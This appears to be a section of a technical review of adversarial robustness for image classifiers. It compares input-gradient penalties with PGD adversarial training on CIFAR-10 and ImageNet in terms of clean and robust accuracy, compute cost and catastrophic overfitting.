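Training on perturbed examples can raise a model's error even when their labels are correct. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and a third feature, x₃, is irrelevant. The features are independent with mean zero, and x₂ has a variance of 0.1 and x₃ a variance of 1. The only training example is (1, 0, 0), with output 1. A linear model that uses the smallest weights that fit this example learns (1, 0, 0) and has an average squared error of 0.1. Robust training adds a perturbed copy, (0, 1, 1), whose correct output is still 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 0.5,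 0.5), and the error rises to 0.275 because the model now puts weight on x₃, an irrelevant feature that varies a lot.

Robust self-training can repair this with unlabelled data. An ordinary model labels the extra examples, and robust training then has to keep the new model's predictions close to those labels. In the example, the weights become (1, 0.91, 0.09) and the error falls to 0.009. The paper proves that the method removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression and also tests it on CIFAR-10. A gradient penalty that forces the output not to change along the perturbation (−1, 1, 1) causes the same damage as the perturbed copy, because it imposes the same condition on the weights.

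If a shortage of data causes the loss of clean accuracy, robustly trained classifiers should do well on the training images and badly on new ones. Yang and colleagues' measurements let us check this for both methods. The table splits the loss of clean accuracy, relative to ordinary training, into the loss on training images and the increase in the gap between training and test accuracy. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

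| Dataset and training | Training images | Test images | Total loss | Loss on training images | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.84% | 83.51% | 10.30 | 0.16 | 10.14 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 13.07 | 5.10 | 7.97 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 97.72% | 93.47% | – | – | – |
| Restricted ImageNet, PGD | 96.22% | 90.33% | 3.14 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
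| Restricted ImageNet, gradient penalty | 91.12% | 88.51% | 4.96 | 6.60 | −1.64 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowers clean accuracy almost entirely because the network generalises poorly. The penalised network also generalises worse than an ordinary one, but it fails to fit some of the training images as well. On Restricted ImageNet, this failure to fit accounts for all of its lost accuracy. More data would therefore probably help PGD training more than it would help the penalty. However, a network trained with a weaker penalty would fit the training images better, and Yang and colleagues did not try to get the best result from any method.

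Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, switches off random units during training. On SVHN it raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68 to 93.05 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.17 to 57.90 percent. On CIFAR-10 it raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 83.51 to 85.20 percent but slightly lowered its robust accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES (β = 6), dropout raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The SVHN and TRADES networks improved on both measures, so they had not already reached a limit set by the images.

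A few hard training images may cause much of the loss in accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. Under PGD training, the network fitted the 10,000 hardest images mainly after the learning rate dropped, when robust overfitting began. Removing hard images improved robust accuracy under PGD training more than it improved clean accuracy under ordinary training. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the network memorises hard images instead of learning anything general from them.

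Extra data reportedly helps adversarial training more than it helps ordinary training. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and CIFAR-100 networks in VanillaBench use additional data, and some leading methods train on images generated by diffusion models. Only one of the 30 ImageNet networks uses extra data, so the shrinking loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet must have other causes.

More data does not always narrow the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, but ordinary training overtook it as they added images. Fragile features could explain this, because a network needs many examples to learn a large number of weakly predictive features. A shortage of data may still cause part of the loss, with fragile features causing the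 rest.

### Attempts to recover clean accuracy in PGD training

Some of the drop in clean accuracy comes from details of the training procedure. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied networks that train on clean and attacked images together, with a penalty on the distance between their internal representations. The penalty usefully moves the attacked representation towards the clean one, but it also moves the clean one towards the attacked one. For over 40 percent of the weights, the penalty pushed in the opposite direction to the classification loss. Batch normalisation also caused a problem by rescaling both kinds of image with the same statistics.

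Waseda and colleagues stopped the penalty from changing the clean representation and kept separate statistics for clean and adversarial images during training. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the first change alone slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Separate statistics alone raised clean accuracy from 82.93 to 84.35 percent, and both changes together raised it to 85.51 percent. A gradient penalty with double backpropagation does not mix statistics because it uses only clean images.

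*Robust Alignment* (April 2026) focuses on images near the decision boundary, which the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a perturbation of only 0.8/255. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, whereas weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. The paper's method therefore uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also adds a term that encourages the output to change smoothly between perturbed versions of an image.

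*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) changes how each training step combines its gradients. For each batch, it computes three weight gradients: one from clean images, one from attacked images, and one from attacked images with the weights also perturbed. It takes a small trial step along each gradient and measures how much the step increases the correct category's lead on the attacked images. It then combines the gradients using three coefficients that add up to 1 and can be negative. A setting R limits how far the coefficients can depart from equal shares.

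The table compares the two 2026 methods with PGD training in the same study. ExGrad uses R = 0.8. ImageNet-100 is a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

| Study | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, PGD → new method | AutoAttack accuracy, PGD → new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Alignment* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| *Robust Alignment* | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 25.02% → 25.65% |
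| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 83.00% → 83.75% | 49.12% → 51.25% |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 53.69% → 57.80% | 24.42% → 27.53% |
| Ye and colleagues | ImageNet-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 75.86% → 73.53% | 44.81% → 45.36% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the new methods improve clean and robust accuracy together, so plain PGD training had not reached the limit of what these networks can do. But the gains in clean accuracy are small compared with the total drop from ordinary training. In Bunzel's comparison, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 93.02 percent on CIFAR-10, over nine points more than one trained with Robust Alignment. On ImageNet-100, ExGrad lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points and raises robust accuracy by half a point. Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training each network, which makes all their figures somewhat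 optimistic.

ExGrad's "clean gradient" is the derivative of the clean loss with respect to the weights, not the pixels, so the method does not penalise the input gradient. ExGrad usually gives the clean gradient a negative coefficient, so the update partly works against fitting the clean images. To test the effect, Ye and colleagues fixed the coefficient at four values on CIFAR-10 with R = 1.

| Coefficient of the clean gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
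|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

The finite-difference gradient penalty of Ororbia and colleagues also subtracts the clean weight gradient when the penalty's strength exceeds its step size. In both methods, the coefficients on the clean and perturbed gradients add up to 1, so a negative clean coefficient gives the rise in loss from clean to perturbed images a weight greater than 1. Making the clean coefficient more negative therefore acts much like raising β in TRADES, and clean accuracy also falls as accuracy under PGD rises.

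## Which method gives more robustness at the same clean accuracy

At equal clean accuracy, PGD training usually gives more robustness than an input-gradient penalty. The margin is close to zero for very weak attacks and can exceed ten points at 8/255. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published between 2018 and 2024. They used different networks, penalties and attacks, and some of their PGD baselines were poor, so the size of the margin is much less certain than its direction.

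### Attacks of about 1/255

The penalty does best against the smallest attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks, all with six convolutional layers of 64 channels, each with batch normalisation and ReLU, followed by a linear layer. Some had an unsquared ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty on the loss gradient, some trained on one-step attacks, and others on seven-step PGD attacks. They varied the strength of each method to get a trade-off curve, and tested the networks against a PGD attack of 0.5 percent of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

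The curves for the penalties, one-step training and PGD training nearly coincided. At this radius and on these networks, the inner search did not improve on the penalties. Differences between methods were detectable in this test, since another penalty, which acts on the differences between class-score gradients, did much worse at high strengths.

The plots show vulnerability rather than robust accuracy. Vulnerability is the share of images whose predicted category an attack can change, including from one wrong category to another. A network with 80 percent clean accuracy and 20 percent vulnerability could have a robust accuracy of 60 percent, if every change affects a correctly classified image, or 80 percent, if none does. Two methods on the same curve can therefore differ in robust accuracy, though probably not by much.

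The small networks may also have limited the performance of PGD training, since Mądry and colleagues found that it needs far more capacity than ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wanted to check the first-order formula, and they say they were not advocating one defence over another.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties gave almost the same curve, although only the ℓ1 norm matches an ℓ∞ attack. The curves were similar because the two norms of the gradient were nearly proportional across networks, so lowering one lowers the other. The norms are nearly proportional when the entries of the gradient behave like independent random numbers of similar size. If the entries are normally distributed, the ℓ1 norm of a CIFAR-10 gradient is about 44 times its ℓ2 norm.

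### Light and heavy penalties

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018) found in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* that the better method depended on the strength of the training. They trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with either a squared ℓ2 penalty on the loss gradient or five-step PGD under an ℓ2 limit. They varied the strength of each method, attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD at several ℓ2 radii, and plotted robust accuracy against clean accuracy.

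At low strengths the penalty was sometimes preferable, because it gave higher clean accuracy while still improving robustness to small perturbations. At high strengths PGD training was better. Bietti and colleagues attribute the change to the first-order approximation breaking down when training has to protect a larger region.

The advantage at low strengths may come from better generalisation. In a separate experiment, the networks trained on only 1,000 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus randomly flipped and cropped copies of them. The strength of each method was chosen to give the best clean accuracy.

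| Network and training images | No penalty or attack | PGD (ℓ2) | Squared ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 1,000 | 50.70% | 51.25% | 55.19% |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 | 45.23% | 45.80% | 49.30% |
| VGG-11, 5,000 | 72.49% | 73.18% | 75.38% |
| ResNet-18, 5,000 | 72.72% | 72.53% | 75.22% |

The penalty raises clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.5 points, and PGD training hardly changes it. Drucker and Le Cun wanted this effect from double backpropagation in 1991. The gain is less reliable without the flipped and cropped copies. In that setting, the penalty beat PGD training in two of the four cases and lost by about half a point in the other two. The gain is probably also smaller on the full training set, where an ordinary network already generalises well.

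Bietti and colleagues also found that ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties performed similarly against ℓ∞ attacks. They suggest that plain stochastic gradient descent may optimise the ℓ1 penalty poorly because the ℓ1 norm is not smooth. That would fit the later finding that strong ℓ1 penalties need an adaptive optimiser, so their ℓ1 curves may understate how well the penalty can perform.

### Attacks of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10

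Finlay and Oberman used a larger network, a 34-layer ResNeXt with ReLU activations, and stronger attacks. They trained the network with the finite-difference version of the squared ℓ1 penalty at two strengths, and with seven-step PGD at two radii. Their paper reports errors on 1,000 test images, which are converted to accuracies in the table.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
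| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| PGD, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |

PGD training at 2/255 beats the stronger penalty in all three columns. The 1.7-point gap in robust accuracy at 2/255 could easily be chance, because it is about one standard error for a sample of this size. The gaps in clean accuracy (almost three points) and in robust accuracy at 8/255 (almost five) are less likely to be chance.

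The weaker penalty and PGD training at 2/255 give nearly equal clean accuracy, with the penalty 0.3 points lower. PGD training is 8.1 points more robust at 2/255 and 16.5 points more robust at 8/255, and sampling error cannot explain differences of that size.

We can make a similar comparison for λ = 1 by mixing the two PGD-trained networks. Suppose a classifier picks one of them at random for each image, choosing the 2/255 network 72 percent of the time. Its expected clean accuracy is 91.0 percent, the same as the penalised network's. Its expected accuracy at 8/255 is at least 48.3 percent, seven points higher than the penalised network's.

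Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training and say that PGD training leads by about 5 percent. That figure fits the network trained at 2/255 and tested at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 leads by 12.7 points at the same test radius but gives up 7.3 points of clean accuracy. Calling the stronger penalty competitive is fair at 2/255 but generous at 8/255.

They also call the penalty competitive in theory, based on their estimated robustness bounds. At 8/255, the estimates imply an accuracy of at least 44.7 percent for the network with λ = 1 and at least 41.7 percent for PGD training at 8/255. But the attacks reduced the penalised network's accuracy to 41.3 percent, below its estimated minimum, while the PGD-trained network kept 54.0 percent. The estimates are therefore too unreliable to rank the two methods.

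### Results for ℓ2 attacks

In Finlay and Oberman's ℓ2 test, the network trained with the stronger squared ℓ2 penalty took slightly larger perturbations to fool, on average, than the one trained with PGD at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was four percentage points lower. At the lighter setting of each method, PGD training did better on both measures. The smallest perturbation that fooled the network averaged 0.66 with PGD and 0.63 with the penalty, and clean accuracy was 93.8 percent with PGD and 92.0 percent with the penalty.

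This test favours the penalty, which matches the ℓ2 limit on the attacks. The PGD-trained networks were the same as before, trained against ℓ∞ attacks. A fair baseline would use PGD training with an ℓ2 limit, but the paper doesn't include one.

Randomised smoothing can be used to check robustness without depending on the strength of an attack. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The size of the majority determines a radius around the image within which, with high statistical confidence, that answer cannot change. Finlay and Oberman applied randomised smoothing to their strongly penalised network and compared the results with those of two published methods, one that trains on Gaussian noise and one that combines noise with adversarial training.

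| Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Training on noise | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| Noise and adversarial training | 74% | 57% | 38% |

At radius 1.0, the penalised network does no better than giving every image the same label. Finlay and Oberman had expected it to perform about as well as training on noise, because training on small noise is equivalent to a squared ℓ2 penalty. The table is only weak evidence against the penalty, because the methods differ in other ways too and smoothing naturally suits networks trained on noise. However, it does not support the idea that the penalty has an advantage under ℓ2.

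Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet results can't be used to compare the two methods, because they did not train a PGD baseline, which would have taken too long. With the squared ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1, the ResNet-50's top-five accuracy under attack rose from 9.8 to 47.2 percent at 2/255, but only from 1.1 to 4.1 percent at 8/255. These were again ℓ∞ attacks, so a penalty on the ℓ1 norm might have done better.

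### Attacks of up to 4/255 on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got the best ImageNet result for a gradient penalty in these studies by training a Swin transformer with an unsquared ℓ1 penalty. That model and its PGD-trained counterpart both started from an ordinary pretrained network, and both were tested with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
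| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD, radius 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |
| Lead of PGD training | −0.58 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 4.54 |

The PGD baseline that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used is sound. A public Swin transformer of the same size, trained with the same recipe, has 76.86 percent clean accuracy and 56.16 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, almost exactly the same as their baseline.

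The penalty was also strong enough for the test. The classification loss had a weight of 0.8, and the penalty, which already contains a factor of 4/255, had a weight of 1.2. The ratio of the weights is 1.5, so by the first-order formula the penalty corresponds to a training radius of 1.5 × 4/255 = 6/255.

The penalised network was trained for another 30 epochs at different weights to see whether a heavier penalty would close the gap. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight to 0.6 gave the highest robust accuracy, 52.48 percent, compared with 56.12 percent for PGD training, and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. At that rate, reducing the original penalised network's clean accuracy to that of PGD training would raise its robust accuracy by about a third of a point. The gap in robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy is therefore about 4.2 points.

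Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say the penalty achieves over 90 percent of the performance of the best adversarial training, which is correct as a ratio of robust accuracies. The difference looks larger when measured by how often the attack succeeds. At 4/255, the attack changes correct answers to wrong ones on 26.2 percent of all images for the penalised network, nearly a quarter more than the 21.1 percent for the PGD-trained one.

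The input-gradient penalty did beat one-step adversarial training. One Swin transformer was trained on one-step attacks from random starting points. At epoch 43, just before its robustness collapsed, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.8 percentage points lower than that of the network trained with the penalty. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52 percent under a one-step attack but 9.78 percent under a 100-step attack. The network trained with the penalty completed all 100 epochs without a collapse.

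Convolutional networks show a smaller gap at this radius. In the ResNet-50 activation experiment, the penalised networks with GELU and SiLU were 2.6 and 2.8 points less robust than their PGD-trained counterparts but had about one point more clean accuracy. The PGD-trained baselines are weaker here, however. The same paper lists a public adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 63.99 percent clean and 34.96 percent robust accuracy, which beats every network in the experiment on both measures. The experiment used a shortened training recipe, and a full one might have helped one method more than the other.

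### Attacks of 8/255 and a weak baseline

One result at 8/255 seems to favour the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. Robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower with the unsquared ℓ1 penalty than with three-step PGD, but clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher, a trade-off many users would accept.

However, the PGD-trained network had only 69.81 percent clean accuracy, which is very low for CIFAR-10. Other studies report much better results for this method on a ResNet-18:

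| Source and training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, PGD | 69.81% | 42.05% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, gradient penalty | 77.74% | 39.60% |
| You and Lee, ten-step PGD | 81.53% | 48.33% |
| *Robust Alignment*, PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |

The published PGD-trained networks are four to five points more accurate than the penalised one on clean images and seven to nine points more accurate under attack. Variants of adversarial training also keep much more clean accuracy. When Ye and colleagues trained a wider network with TRADES, raising β from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.94 to 82.40 percent and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.23 to 53.12 percent.

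The training radius of the baseline is also unclear. The paper's table labels it as 4, presumably meaning 4/255, but the test used 8/255. If the label is right, PGD training used only half the radius of the test attack. But training at a smaller radius normally raises clean accuracy, as Finlay and Oberman's two PGD-trained networks illustrate, so the label makes the low clean accuracy even harder to explain. The label may be left over from the ImageNet experiments.

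A poor training recipe is a more likely cause. The ordinary network in the same table reached only 89.38 percent after 50 epochs, while Bunzel lists 93.02 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18. If the recipe was poor for every method, a better one would probably improve the penalised network too. The published figures therefore undermine the penalty's apparent advantage in clean accuracy, but we cannot estimate from them how far behind PGD training it would be if both had good settings.

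### How the gap grows with the radius

The next table lists the ℓ∞ comparisons that include robust accuracy. Each difference is the accuracy with the penalty minus the accuracy with PGD training, in percentage points. For the ResNeXt, the table compares the penalty at λ = 0.1 with PGD training at 2/255 because their clean accuracies are nearly equal.

| Test radius | Network and dataset | Penalty | Clean | Robust |
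|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Swin, ImageNet | Unsquared ℓ1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2/255 | Swin, ImageNet | Unsquared ℓ1 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| 2/255 | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Squared ℓ1 | −0.3 | −8.1 |
| 4/255 | Swin, ImageNet | Unsquared ℓ1 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| 4/255 | ResNet-50 with GELU, ImageNet | Unsquared ℓ1 | +1.0 | −2.6 |
| 8/255 | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Squared ℓ1 | −0.3 | −16.5 |
| 8/255 | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Unsquared ℓ1 | +7.9 | −2.5 |

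For the Swin and ResNeXt networks, which were attacked at more than one radius, the gap between the two methods widens as the radius grows. This is probably because the first-order formula fails further from the image, which is consistent with the penalised Swin transformer's higher loss at that distance.

The widening gap is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because larger attacks cause more errors under both methods. Attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 lower the penalised Swin transformer's accuracy by 5.7, 11.6 and 26.2 percentage points, and the PGD-trained one's by 4.7, 9.8 and 21.1 points. The penalised network's drops are therefore larger by a nearly constant proportion: 21, 18 and 24 percent. For the ResNeXt, the proportion falls from 74 percent at 2/255 to 34 percent at 8/255. The gap could widen in much the same way if the penalised network were slightly more sensitive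 to attacks of every size.

The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may also make the penalty look better than it is. PGD training used a radius of 4/255 for the Swin transformer, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller training radius might have widened these gaps. Under attacks of 2/255, the ResNeXt trained at 2/255 was 6.1 points more accurate than the one trained at 8/255, which suggests that the effect can be large. A fair test at small radii would tune both methods for those radii, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did by plotting whole curves.

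Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked the Swin transformers with 100-step PGD at radii up to 32/255. The accuracy gap between the two networks widened at radii above 4/255 but stayed below ten percentage points throughout. The gap must eventually close at larger radii, because the accuracy of both networks falls towards zero.

Their gradient measurements suggest another reason for the gap. Most of the clean images that the PGD-trained transformer misclassifies have large gradients, whereas many of those misclassified by the penalised transformer, trained with a weight of 1.4, have small gradients. Flattening the loss around a misclassified image does not improve robust accuracy. The penalty may therefore be partly wasted on such images, while PGD training keeps gradients small mainly around images that the network classifies correctly. One could test this by applying the penalty only to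 correctly classified images.

### Penalising the gradient at perturbed images

If the penalty's weakness is that it is computed only at clean images, computing it at perturbed images should help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried this on the Swin transformer, perturbing images with random noise and with three-step PGD attacks, both of size 4/255.

| Where training applied the penalty | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
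|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 77.76% | 51.66% |
| Images with Gaussian noise | 77.84% | 52.04% |
| Images attacked with PGD | 76.62% | 56.49% |
| No penalty, PGD training only | 77.20% | 56.12% |

Random noise raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points, but that network had also trained for ten extra epochs. The first row appears to describe the same network as the earlier Swin table, which reports a slightly different robust accuracy of 51.58 percent, so differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful here.

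Combining the input-gradient penalty with PGD training gives the highest robust accuracy, but nearly all of it comes from PGD training. The combined network started from the PGD-trained transformer and trained with the penalty for only one epoch. It gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy, which could be just the usual trade-off between the two. Longer training at several penalty strengths would show whether the penalty adds anything to PGD.

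Bietti and colleagues had more promising results when they combined PGD training with a limit on the spectral norm of each layer's filters, which is the most that the filters can amplify a small change in their input. The limit alone did not make networks robust, but adding it to PGD training improved robustness. Very tight limits lowered clean accuracy but could still help against strong attacks, such as those with an ℓ2 radius of 1. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the limit controls the network's stability more directly. In networks trained with PGD alone, the product of the spectral norms rose as predictions near the data became more stable, so these networks may be stable only close to the training images.

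### How much of the evidence concerns squared penalties

The studies with the best results for a gradient penalty used the unsquared form. Only two of the four studies compared the squared form, which most of Finlay and Oberman's theory supports, with PGD training. Bietti and colleagues tested a squared ℓ2 penalty on one small network, and Finlay and Oberman tested squared ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties at two strengths each. Both studies used ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and predate AutoAttack.

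The squared penalty looks worse than the unsquared one. At 2/255 it trails PGD training by 8.1 points on the ResNeXt, while the unsquared penalty trails by 1.2 points on the Swin transformer. One reason may be that the squared penalty puts less pressure on images with small gradients. But the two experiments also differ in dataset, architecture, activation function and optimiser, and only the squared penalty used finite differences, so any of these could explain the gap. Training one smooth convolutional network with both penalties, at several strengths, would show whether squaring is responsible.

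### A comparison from 2026

A related method shows the same dependence on the radius. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replace the inner search with a penalty on the network's response along one direction in pixel space for each hidden layer, rather than on the input gradient. To find these directions, they rewrite each ReLU layer as a linear map that removes one direction from the layer's values. The forward pass already determines the removed direction, and multiplying it back through the weights gives the corresponding direction in pixel space.

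Attackers rely on these directions. Removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42 percent.

Johnson and Rim tested the method on MNIST under AutoAttack and measured each perturbation as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length. It matched 40-step PGD training up to a fraction of 0.012 and three-step PGD training up to 0.02. A typical digit has a length of about 9, so these fractions correspond to perturbations of about 0.1 and 0.2. Beyond these sizes, PGD training was more robust, as expected, because the method they tested describes the network only near the clean image.

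They argue that only small perturbations matter, because the customary radii are now well above the level at which a person would notice the change. If they are right, it matters less that the penalty does worse than PGD training at 8/255. But this does not make the penalty the better choice, because PGD training can also use a small radius, and at about 1/255 the penalty's best available result is a tie with PGD training.

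## What each method costs to train

A gradient penalty usually gives less robustness than PGD training, so the main practical reason to use one is to save compute. It takes less compute than PGD training with three or seven attack steps, but no less than single-step adversarial training, which has improved a great deal since 2020.

### Passes through the network

A forward pass computes the scores for a batch of images, and a backward pass computes derivatives. Ordinary training takes one of each per weight update. Every PGD step adds another forward and backward pass to find the input gradient, so PGD training with K steps takes 2K + 2 passes per update. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for a gradient penalty with double backpropagation.

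| Training | Passes per update | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarial, one step | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 |
| PGD, two steps | 6 | 3 |
| PGD, three steps | 8 | 4 |
| PGD, seven steps | 16 | 8 |
| PGD, ten steps | 22 | 11 |

By this count, training with the penalty takes 77 percent less work than ten-step PGD training, 38 percent less than three-step and 17 percent less than two-step. One-step training takes 20 percent less work than the penalty.

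### Measured times and memory

On the Swin transformer, the measured times match the count almost exactly. With eight V100 GPUs, a batch took 0.749 seconds in ordinary training, 1.848 with the penalty and 2.943 with three-step PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say a full run of 100 epochs takes roughly a week on this hardware. If that refers to PGD training, using the penalty instead saves about two and a half days. Robust accuracy at 4/255 is 4.5 points lower with the penalty than with PGD.

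Finlay and Oberman had reported a larger saving on CIFAR-10 in 2019, using a single consumer GPU. Ordinary training took 2.06 hours, training with the squared ℓ1 penalty about 5.2, and seven-step PGD training 10.8 hours at radius 2/255 and 12.1 at 8/255. But they computed the penalty with finite differences, which they describe as roughly 50 percent faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. Double backpropagation would have taken almost eight hours if that means 1.5 times the speed, or over ten if it means half the time, in which case most of the saving disappears.

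On ImageNet, their penalised networks took 32.6 and 33.9 hours to train on four GPUs, compared with 20.3 hours for ordinary training. That is 61 to 67 percent longer, somewhat above the 50 percent they give in their introduction.

Counting passes can overstate how long PGD training takes. Finlay and Oberman's seven-step training took five to six times as long as ordinary training, although counting passes gives eight. In Johnson and Rim's PGD training on MNIST, an epoch with K attack steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each attack step took half as long as an ordinary training step. One likely reason is that an attack step needs derivatives only for the pixels, so good code can skip those for the weights. At that rate, three-step PGD training takes 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, the same ratio as for the penalty on the Swin transformer. Better code might also speed up the penalty,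 but the penalty isn't guaranteed to be faster than PGD with few steps.

PGD training uses less memory than double backpropagation. It can discard the intermediate values of each attack step before starting the next, so its memory use does not grow with K. Double backpropagation must keep the values from both the forward and the first backward pass until the end. Etmann describes it as backpropagation through a network twice as deep, which suggests that it needs about twice the memory. This may force a user to train with smaller batches.

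### One step from a random start

The simplest one-step method trains on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method. Networks trained this way often have no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that starting each perturbation at a random point was enough to fix this in their experiments.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation η, with every entry between −ε and ε.
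2. Compute the input gradient at x + η.
3. Add 1.25ε times the sign of the gradient to η.
4. Cut any entry outside the range from −ε to ε back to the limit.
5. Update the weights using the loss at the resulting image.

The reported robustness was on a par with that of PGD training, and each epoch took as much computation as two ordinary epochs. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation also worked, though slightly less well.

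The random start makes the perturbation a little smaller. At radius 8/255 the step is 10/255, so a pixel reaches the limit unless it started more than 2/255 in the direction opposite to the step. 62.5 percent of pixels reach the limit, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is about 89 percent of what a full step from the clean image would give. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute much of the random start's benefit to this shortening, because the first-order approximation is more accurate over a smaller distance.

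### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting remains the main risk of one-step training. When it occurs, as it did with the Swin transformer, accuracy under PGD collapses, often within a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked this failure in a wide convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without random starts. One-step and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts after 4,000 weight updates, but PGD raised it far more after 60,000. The loss had become sharply curved near the images, so a single long step no longer led to a high loss. Training then used these weak perturbations, so the network did not learn to resist stronger ones.

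Random starts make a collapse less likely but do not prevent it. Teymourian and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 architectures with the method of Wong and colleagues at 8/255. A PreActResNet-18 reached 42.48 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18, which is almost the same network, averaged 14.15 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. A WideResNet-28 reached 84.12 percent on clean images, 92.10 percent under the one-step attack and zero under AutoAttack. Stopping training before the collapse preserves some robustness, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the resulting network is suboptimal.

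A gradient penalty has an advantage here, since the penalised Swin transformer trained for 100 epochs without collapsing. But training with the penalty can still fail, as it did for the ReLU ResNet-50.

### Gradient regularisation as a repair

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding a term that acts on the input gradient. Their method, GradAlign, keeps the one-step attack and adds this penalty to the loss:

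λ · [1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))]

Here g(x) is the input gradient at the clean image, g(x + η) is the gradient after a random perturbation η within the radius, and cos is their cosine similarity. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way.

For example, suppose the gradient is (2, −3, 6) at the clean image and (−2, 3, 6) nearby. The cosine similarity is 23/49, so the penalty is 0.53λ. A signed step of size ε chosen at the clean image should raise the loss by 11ε, but where the second gradient applies, the same step raises the loss by only ε(−2 − 3 + 6) = ε. Aligning the gradients makes a single step a better substitute for a multi-step search.

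GradAlign controls the gradient's direction but not its size, because multiplying both gradients by ten doesn't change the cosine between them. An ordinary gradient penalty shrinks the gradient at the clean image without requiring its direction to stay the same nearby. In GradAlign, training on the adversarial examples reduces the loss, and the regulariser keeps those examples effective.

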